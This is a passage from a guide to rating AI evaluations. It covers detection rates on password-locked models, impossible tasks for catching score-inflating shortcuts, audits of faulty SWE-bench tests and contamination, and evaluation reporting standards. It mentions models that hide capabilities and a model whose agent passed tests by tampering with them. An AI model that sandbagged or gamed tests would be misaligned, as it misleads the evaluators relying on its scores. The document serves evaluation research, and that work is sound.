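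The organisers need to decide beforehand what counts as finding the capability, for example a measured score of at least 63%, nine tenths of the true score. If the team succeeds with 8 of 10 such models, its detection rate is 80%. This rate describes the evaluation rather than the model, and comes close to measuring effectiveness directly. With only ten models, the 95% Wilson interval is about 49% to 94%. Finding 80 of 100 would narrow it to between 71% and 87%, provided the hundred weren't all slight variations on one model.

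The detection rate determines how reassuring a negative result is. Suppose there is a 30% chance, before testing, that a new model has a dangerous capability. If the evaluation finds the capability 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a negative result lowers the chance to:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8%

The chance would fall to 2.5% at a detection rate of 94%, but only to 18% at a rate of 49%. So the ten known models leave a wide range of possible conclusions about the new one.

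The check should also include models that lack the capability, and the team shouldn't know which models have it. Otherwise the team could get a perfect detection rate by declaring every model capable. If the team wrongly reports the capability in 1 of 10 of these models, its false-alarm rate is 10%, with an interval from about 2% to 40%.

Evaluators can use impossible tasks to test whether a transcript scanner catches the shortcuts that inflate scores. If a program's specification contradicts the tests that mark it, no solution that follows the specification can pass, so every pass is a shortcut. An evaluator can mix a few dozen of these tasks into the run and count how many of the passes the scanner flags. The number of passes is a poor estimate of cheating on ordinary tasks, because a model is less likely to take a shortcut when it can solve the task properly.

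### Do detection rates apply to ordinary models?

A team that finds 80% of the hidden capabilities in password-locked models won't necessarily find 80% of those in commercial models. The lock may be easier to break than anything that arises in normal training, because somebody added it recently and for one purpose. It could also be harder to break, if its designers trained the model to resist the methods the team uses. An ordinary model may also score too low because of a poor prompt or a missing tool, and testing on locked models doesn't cover those causes.

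The team may also behave differently in an exercise. People who know that some of the models have hidden abilities will keep trying after a low score, but on a routine evaluation with a deadline they may accept the same score. Giving them a known model as if it were a normal job would test their usual work more fairly, if the organisation can do this without misleading anybody who has to act on the result.

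The locked models are also likely to be smaller or older than the newest commercial ones. A detection rate from last year's models could be too high for a model that is better at recognising tests. It would help to use several kinds of known model, such as some with a password, some that refuse and some with a deliberately broken tool. If the team finds 9 of 10 broken tools but only 3 of 10 locked abilities, the separate rates are far more useful than the 60% average.

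Comparisons between evaluation methods probably carry over to ordinary models better than the rates themselves do. If a method with transcript checks finds 8 of 10 hidden capabilities and one without them finds 3 of the same 10, the first is likely to be better on ordinary models. But ten models are too few for much confidence. If the first method found everything the second did, they disagreed on five models, and five disagreements would all favour the same method by chance about 6% of the time.

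## Rating the evaluation itself

A detection rate measures how often an evaluation finds a hidden capability, not whether its questions are sound or whether anyone else could rerun it. Several groups have tried to rate evaluations more broadly, but their ratings are hard to compare because some cover a benchmark's documentation, some its tasks and tests, and some the reports of its results.

### Rating the design and the documentation

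*BetterBench* (2024) rates how well a benchmark's developers designed and documented it. It defines a good benchmark as one that is easy to interpret, clear about its purpose and scope, and usable. It scores 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for foundation models (large general-purpose models), on 46 criteria taken from expert interviews and earlier literature. It reports differences in quality both among the foundation-model benchmarks and among the other eight, and it includes a checklist of minimum requirements for developers of new benchmarks.

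A reviewer can judge criteria like these mostly from a benchmark's paper, website and code, so this kind of rating takes fairly little work. But a reviewer who only reads the documentation won't notice errors in the benchmark's answer key.

### Rating the tasks and the graders

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, assesses whether passing a task requires the intended skill (task validity), whether a pass means that the agent really did the task (outcome validity), and what the benchmark's developers disclose (reporting). *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) summarises the results for ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

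The size of each benchmark's error is more useful than a count of flawed benchmarks, because the errors varied widely. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the time. A scorer that only compares the final database with the right one will pass such an agent whenever the right response is to change nothing. In OSWorld, broken parts of the scorer led it to underestimate performance on the Chrome tasks by 28%. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, the error was only 1.4–5.2%.

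Strong models should do better than weak ones on a sound test item. Discrimination measures how far this holds, as the correlation across models between the score on one item and the score on all the others. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports a discrimination of 0.84 for one MMLU question and values near or below zero for others.

High discrimination doesn't show that an item measures the right skill. The same paper examined 1,000 items from bAbI, an older test of simple deduction. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. If the test measured only deduction, the animal in the answer shouldn't matter. But when the researchers grouped items that models tended to get right or wrong together, all 240 items with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer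 "wolf" fell into another. The scores therefore partly reflect which animals a model tends to name.

### A good rating that didn't last

SWE-bench Verified had unusually thorough quality control. It consists of 500 reported issues from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 93 software developers helped screen 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench. Three of them reviewed each problem, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound. Epoch AI later reviewed the benchmark and estimated its error rate at 5–10%, which it called "relatively low".

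OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit that contradicts this estimate. The audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

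Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16.4% of the benchmark, well above Epoch's estimate. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that a strong model tended to fail. An audit of those problems could find tests that reject good code but would have missed most tests that accept bad code.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked for mistakes among the passes. Four maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, and would have rejected many of them. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a project could use the code as it stands. Not every rejection is a scoring error, though, because a maintainer may reject working code that is hard to read.

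OpenAI also looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns to see what they had memorised. GPT-5 was given the answers, so in the strongest cases another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

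Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't mention, a model that remembers the original fix can pass, while one that only works out a correct solution will probably fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its reasoning included a parameter name that the tests required but the task didn't explicitly ask for, and the software version that introduced the parameter.

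The faults also mattered more as models improved. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems in 2024, so the 82 faulty ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures, and the same 82 problems could in principle account for most of them. An unchanged benchmark can be good enough for one generation of models and misleading for the next. A rating should therefore include its date and, ideally, the range of scores for which it holds.

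Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though it still gives the old estimate of 5–10%. The label is a useful warning, but the page doesn't define it or list the other possible ratings, so readers can't tell how bad a benchmark has to be to receive it.

A label for the whole benchmark also leaves out how a particular organisation runs it. Epoch excludes 16 problems that don't work reliably on its computers, and it deletes the later history of each project so models can't look up the human fix. In February 2026 it upgraded its agent, its test environments and its token limits, and scores rose significantly. The problems stayed the same, so a rating of the problems alone would not have changed.

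### The replacement had the same trouble

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has retracted its recommendation.

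The engineers were stricter than the agents, especially about tests that let incomplete work pass. They chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so the estimate excludes any faults the filter missed.

Models can still pass some "broken" tasks. If no model could pass any of the 249, the highest possible score would be 66%, but leading models had already reached 80.3%. A model with that score must have passed at least 105 of the 249 (or 56 of the 200 on the agents' count). Some of those tests may have been too weak, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered a hidden requirement. It would therefore be wrong to subtract 30% from every score or add 30% to it.

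A flawed benchmark can still serve a narrow purpose. Northfield planned to run SWE-Bench Pro tasks only to check that its providers were serving the models properly, by comparing its own scores with the developers' published ones. The broken tasks affect both scores in much the same way, so the comparison still works. But either score would be poor evidence of how many real bugs a model can fix.

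OpenAI isn't a neutral auditor, because its models compete on both benchmarks. But it had recommended both, and published enough examples from SWE-bench Verified for others to check its reasoning.

### Rating the reports

A score from a sound benchmark is still hard to use if the report leaves out the settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem across 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. To decide what a report should contain, the researchers reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, extracted 730 recommendations and interviewed people who run evaluations or use them in policy work.

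An Evaluation Card combines three kinds of information. The results come from Every Eval Ever, a shared format and public collection with converters for Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness. Benchmark descriptions come from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to extract them from papers and other documentation. Public catalogues supply facts about the models, such as release dates. The software then matches different names for the same thing, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

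It also traces each score to its exact source. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to the model's accuracy on one part of MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Readers can choose a plain-language summary or a research view with technical details.

Each card has four signals:

| Signal | How the software computes it | Result for the whole collection |
|---|---|---|
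| Reproducibility | Flags a result if the temperature or the maximum output length is missing. Results for agents also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits. | Flagged 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
| Completeness | Gives each of 28 fields a value from 0 (empty) to 1 (filled in) and takes the average | Median benchmark: 10.7% |
| Provenance | Records who reported the score, whether anyone else did, and which risks are associated with the benchmark | Only one party reported 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs |
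| Comparability | Flags scores for the same model, benchmark and metric that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range | Flagged 94 of 181 groups with scores from several organisations |

A report can avoid the reproducibility flag by giving the temperature and output length, even if it omits the prompt, so the 3.5% of results without the flag aren't necessarily reproducible. The flag can also be unfair, because some models don't let the user set a temperature. Still, reports do omit basic settings, especially when they come from developers. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. Every result for an agent benchmark lacked the plan and the limits.

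The completeness figure needs more caution. A partly filled field counts in proportion, so a benchmark with 20 full fields, 2 half-full ones and 6 empty ones would score 21/28, or 75%. The median of 10.7% is equivalent to 3 full fields out of 28. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have an automatically generated description, and having one seems to explain most of the difference in scores. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a description had a completeness of 93% and the others 11%. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has run the benchmark's documentation through the software.

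The single party reporting a score is often an outsider, so the provenance figure doesn't mean that nearly all scores come from the developers themselves. Scores that only the developer had reported made up 15.1% of the total for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. Outside checks are therefore scarcest for agent benchmarks, where the choice of scaffold and budget matters most.

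For comparability, the software divides the gap between the highest and lowest scores by the metric's full range:

divergence = (highest score − lowest score) / (top of scale − bottom of scale)

It does this for both different set-ups and different organisations. Three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, a divergence of 14.2 percentage points, which is nearly three times the threshold. The divergence was larger for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, where Hugging Face reported 20.9% and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may not have tested the same model.

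The 94 flagged groups are 51.9% of the 181 in which several organisations' scores could be compared. Reuel and colleagues also report that 7.2% of all multi-party model-benchmark pairs have a flag. The 51.9% figure better reflects how often scores disagree when a comparison is possible, but the 181 groups are a tiny and probably unrepresentative part of the collection.

The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, and neither does the similar limit for copied benchmarks in Inspect Evals. Two identical runs of model A from the discussion of error bars would differ by more than 5 points about 5% of the time with 200 questions, and about a third of the time with 50. A flag is a reason to check the settings and the size of the test, but doesn't by itself show that either organisation made a mistake.

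### Why complete reporting isn't rigour

Evaluation Cards have no letter grades, pass marks or rankings. Reuel and colleagues want to make gaps in reporting visible without enforcing a standard. They also worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

Complete documentation is easy to confuse with a good evaluation. A chemistry test with wrong answers for a fifth of its questions could still get a completeness score of 100% if its documentation carefully describes its purpose, format, scoring and intended users. Accurate documentation can also leave out the most important limitation, because the software that creates the descriptions checks facts and doesn't look for omissions. The cards have no separate field for contamination, and they mostly don't cover pilot studies or decisions made before the run.

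A well-documented benchmark can still have poorly documented results. MMLU-Pro has 26 of the 28 fields filled in, but 98% of its 5,079 reported results lack at least one setting needed to rerun the evaluation.

*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual records, including Inspect logs. Its software checks each record and marks each piece of information as present, partial or missing. Running it twice on the same record gives identical results, but the rating has the same limit, since a field can be present but wrong.

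### Multiplying the weaknesses

All these ratings cover different parts of an evaluation, so it is tempting to combine them. Caban proposes multiplying three values between 0 and 1:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ is how well the tasks represent the capability, V₂ is how closely simulated users match real ones, and V₃ is how well the marking agrees with an independent reference. If the values are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.75, the total validity is at most their product, 0.42, although their average is 0.75. Caban advises against basing important deployment decisions on an evaluation with a total validity of 0.50 or less, unless someone has validated it independently.

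The reasoning behind this is sound. Perfect marking can't make up for a task that measures the wrong thing, and several modest weaknesses can add up to a serious one. Caban also cites good evidence that simulated users are a weak point. In one study, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulation also matched real users who spoke African American Vernacular English less well than those who spoke Standard American English, with average calibration errors of 20.3% and 11.7% respectively.

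In Caban's survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 reported no measure of agreement between markers that corrects for chance. This count is fairly reliable, because Caban and three language models coded all the papers separately and agreed closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.834). Caban's larger claim, that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable or incomplete measure or none, is less reliable. Caban reports an alpha of only 0.549 for it, below the 0.67 minimum that Caban recommends even for exploratory work, and the four coders' estimates ranged from 60.7% to 84.4%. The papers were also chosen to illustrate different problems, so neither figure describes the whole field.

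The formula itself is much weaker. Caban calls it a heuristic, not a theorem, and its three values aren't the same kind of quantity. SWE-bench gets a V₁ of 0.59 because extra test cases changed 41% of its leaderboard. But that percentage doesn't measure how many tasks are invalid, since a few bad tasks can reorder many models with similar scores. For τ-bench, the V₁ of 0.62 comes from the airline tasks and the V₂ of 0.88 or 0.80 from the retail tasks, so their product describes neither set.

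Another problem with V₃ is that it can depend on the model under test. Consider the judge from the section on scoring, which accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its Cohen's kappa is 0.85 when it marks a model with a true score of 60%, but 0.62 when the true score is 10%. Its error rates are the same in both cases, yet it would meet Caban's threshold of 0.80 for deployment decisions only with the first model. An evaluator can also correct for known error rates like these, and a simple product doesn't account for that correction.

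Caban doesn't calculate a total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations. Three of the four benchmarks involved mark answers with a fixed rule, and Caban argues that their reliability is undefined because there is no second marker. But an evaluator can measure it by having people mark the same outputs and comparing their marks with the rule's. Caban cites a study that did this for a text-matching rule and found a kappa of only 0.049 with each of two people. The three benchmarks lack such a measurement, and Caban is right not to invent one.

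### One score for effectiveness

Suppose somebody had measured everything needed to rate an evaluation from 0 to 1 on precision, scorer accuracy, item validity and elicitation. A lopsided evaluation gets 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, while an even one gets 0.75 on all four. Which is better depends on how the scores are combined:

| Rule | Lopsided evaluation | Even evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.75 | 0.75 |
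| Average with 10% weight on elicitation, 30% on each other part | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Average with 40% weight on elicitation, 20% on each other part | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Product | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Lowest part | 0.30 | 0.75 |

No weighting is right for every purpose. The lopsided evaluation is poor at getting models to show what they can do, so a pass is still good evidence of a capability, but a failure is weak evidence that the model lacks it. A developer who wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous should therefore prefer the even evaluation. Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* similarly argues that a single total from many tests is hard to interpret without knowing the threat, because whether a model that passes 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat.

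There is a reasonable case for rating an evaluation with a single number. A hospital manager or civil servant may have to choose among 40 evaluations in an afternoon, and won't read an audit of each. A published number also gives benchmark authors a reason to fix their mistakes, just as a hygiene rating in the window gives a restaurant a reason to clean its kitchen. Four separate values are easier to ignore, and a developer can quote whichever looks best.

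For most evaluations, nobody knows the models' true capabilities, so we can't check the weights used to rate an evaluation against them. Known-answer checks provide some of this information, but only for particular models and particular ways of hiding a capability.

The four parts also have no common unit. An item validity of 0.9 might mean that a tenth of the questions are faulty, while a scorer accuracy of 0.9 might mean that a tenth of the marks are wrong. Precision isn't naturally a proportion, so someone has to decide whether a standard error of 3 points deserves 0.9 or 0.6. That choice can change the ranking as much as the weights do.

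A single number would also be easy to game. Precision is usually the easiest part to improve, because the evaluator only has to run more items. Raising the lopsided evaluation's precision from 0.9 to 1 would increase its simple average to 0.775, above that of the even evaluation, without improving its poor elicitation.

Using the lowest part avoids that trick and shows which part most needs fixing. However, an evaluator can avoid reporting a low value for elicitation by never measuring it. An unmeasured part must therefore be reported as "not measured" rather than dropped from the calculation. It shouldn't count as zero, since it may be fine.

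A single number is probably most useful as a first filter. A buyer could reject any evaluation whose lowest measured part is below an agreed level, then compare the remaining evaluations part by part. Publishing a total to two decimal places would suggest a precision that nobody currently has.

### What the EU asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also avoids a single score. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models, those that may pose systemic risks. Signatories commit to rigorous evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

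A test is internally valid if it has no methodological faults in its own setting, such as a broken scorer. It is externally valid if its results are a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. It is reproducible if the same inputs, source code and conditions give consistent results. The code also requires strong elicitation, including efforts to prevent a model from hiding what it can do.

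These requirements cover more than an Evaluation Card does, because a developer could fill in every field of the card and still have a scorer that rejects correct answers. But the requirements are principles without numerical thresholds. Two companies could both claim external validity, one after comparing its test with real use and the other after a short discussion. Outsiders can tell these claims apart only if the evidence accompanies them.

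### A short form to publish beside a score

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED), proposes that any evaluator report at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflict of interest. Most of the settings belong in a longer record, such as Northfield's protocol. A reader who sees only the score mainly needs to know what could be wrong with it and whether anyone has checked.

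The form below does this for Northfield's model A, using invented details. The score includes the corrections for shortcuts and broken runs. The form gives the evidence for each part and doesn't add the parts up.

| Question | Northfield's answer |
|---|---|
| What is the score, and what does it support? | 61.1% of attempts at 150 past bugs. It supports a claim about similar bugs in this booking system. |
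| How precise is it? | The 95% interval is 54% to 68%, with all attempts at the same bug counted together. |
| Are the items sound? | Two engineers checked 40 bugs at random and found 2 with faulty tests. The share in all the bugs could be between 1% and 17%. |
| Is the marking right? | A programmer reviewed 30 passes and 30 failures. One pass and two failures were wrong. |
| Did the model have a fair chance? | Ten prompts tried, one agent, 10 million tokens per attempt. No check with a model of known ability: **not measured**. |
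| What did the transcripts show? | 18 passes by tampering with the tests and 27 broken attempts. Northfield closed the loophole and reran them all. The score was 60.0% before these corrections. |
| Could the model have seen the answers? | Unlikely. The bugs and their fixes have never been public, and the agent had no internet access. |
| Can others rerun it? | The settings, code and marks for each bug are available. The bugs are private, but an outside auditor may inspect them. |
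| Who ran it? | Northfield, which is choosing a product. Neither developer paid for the test or saw the items. |
| When should someone check it again? | When a model passes 80%, because faulty tests could then account for a large share of its failures. |
| What is the weakest part? | Elicitation. A low score may understate what the model could do with a better agent. |
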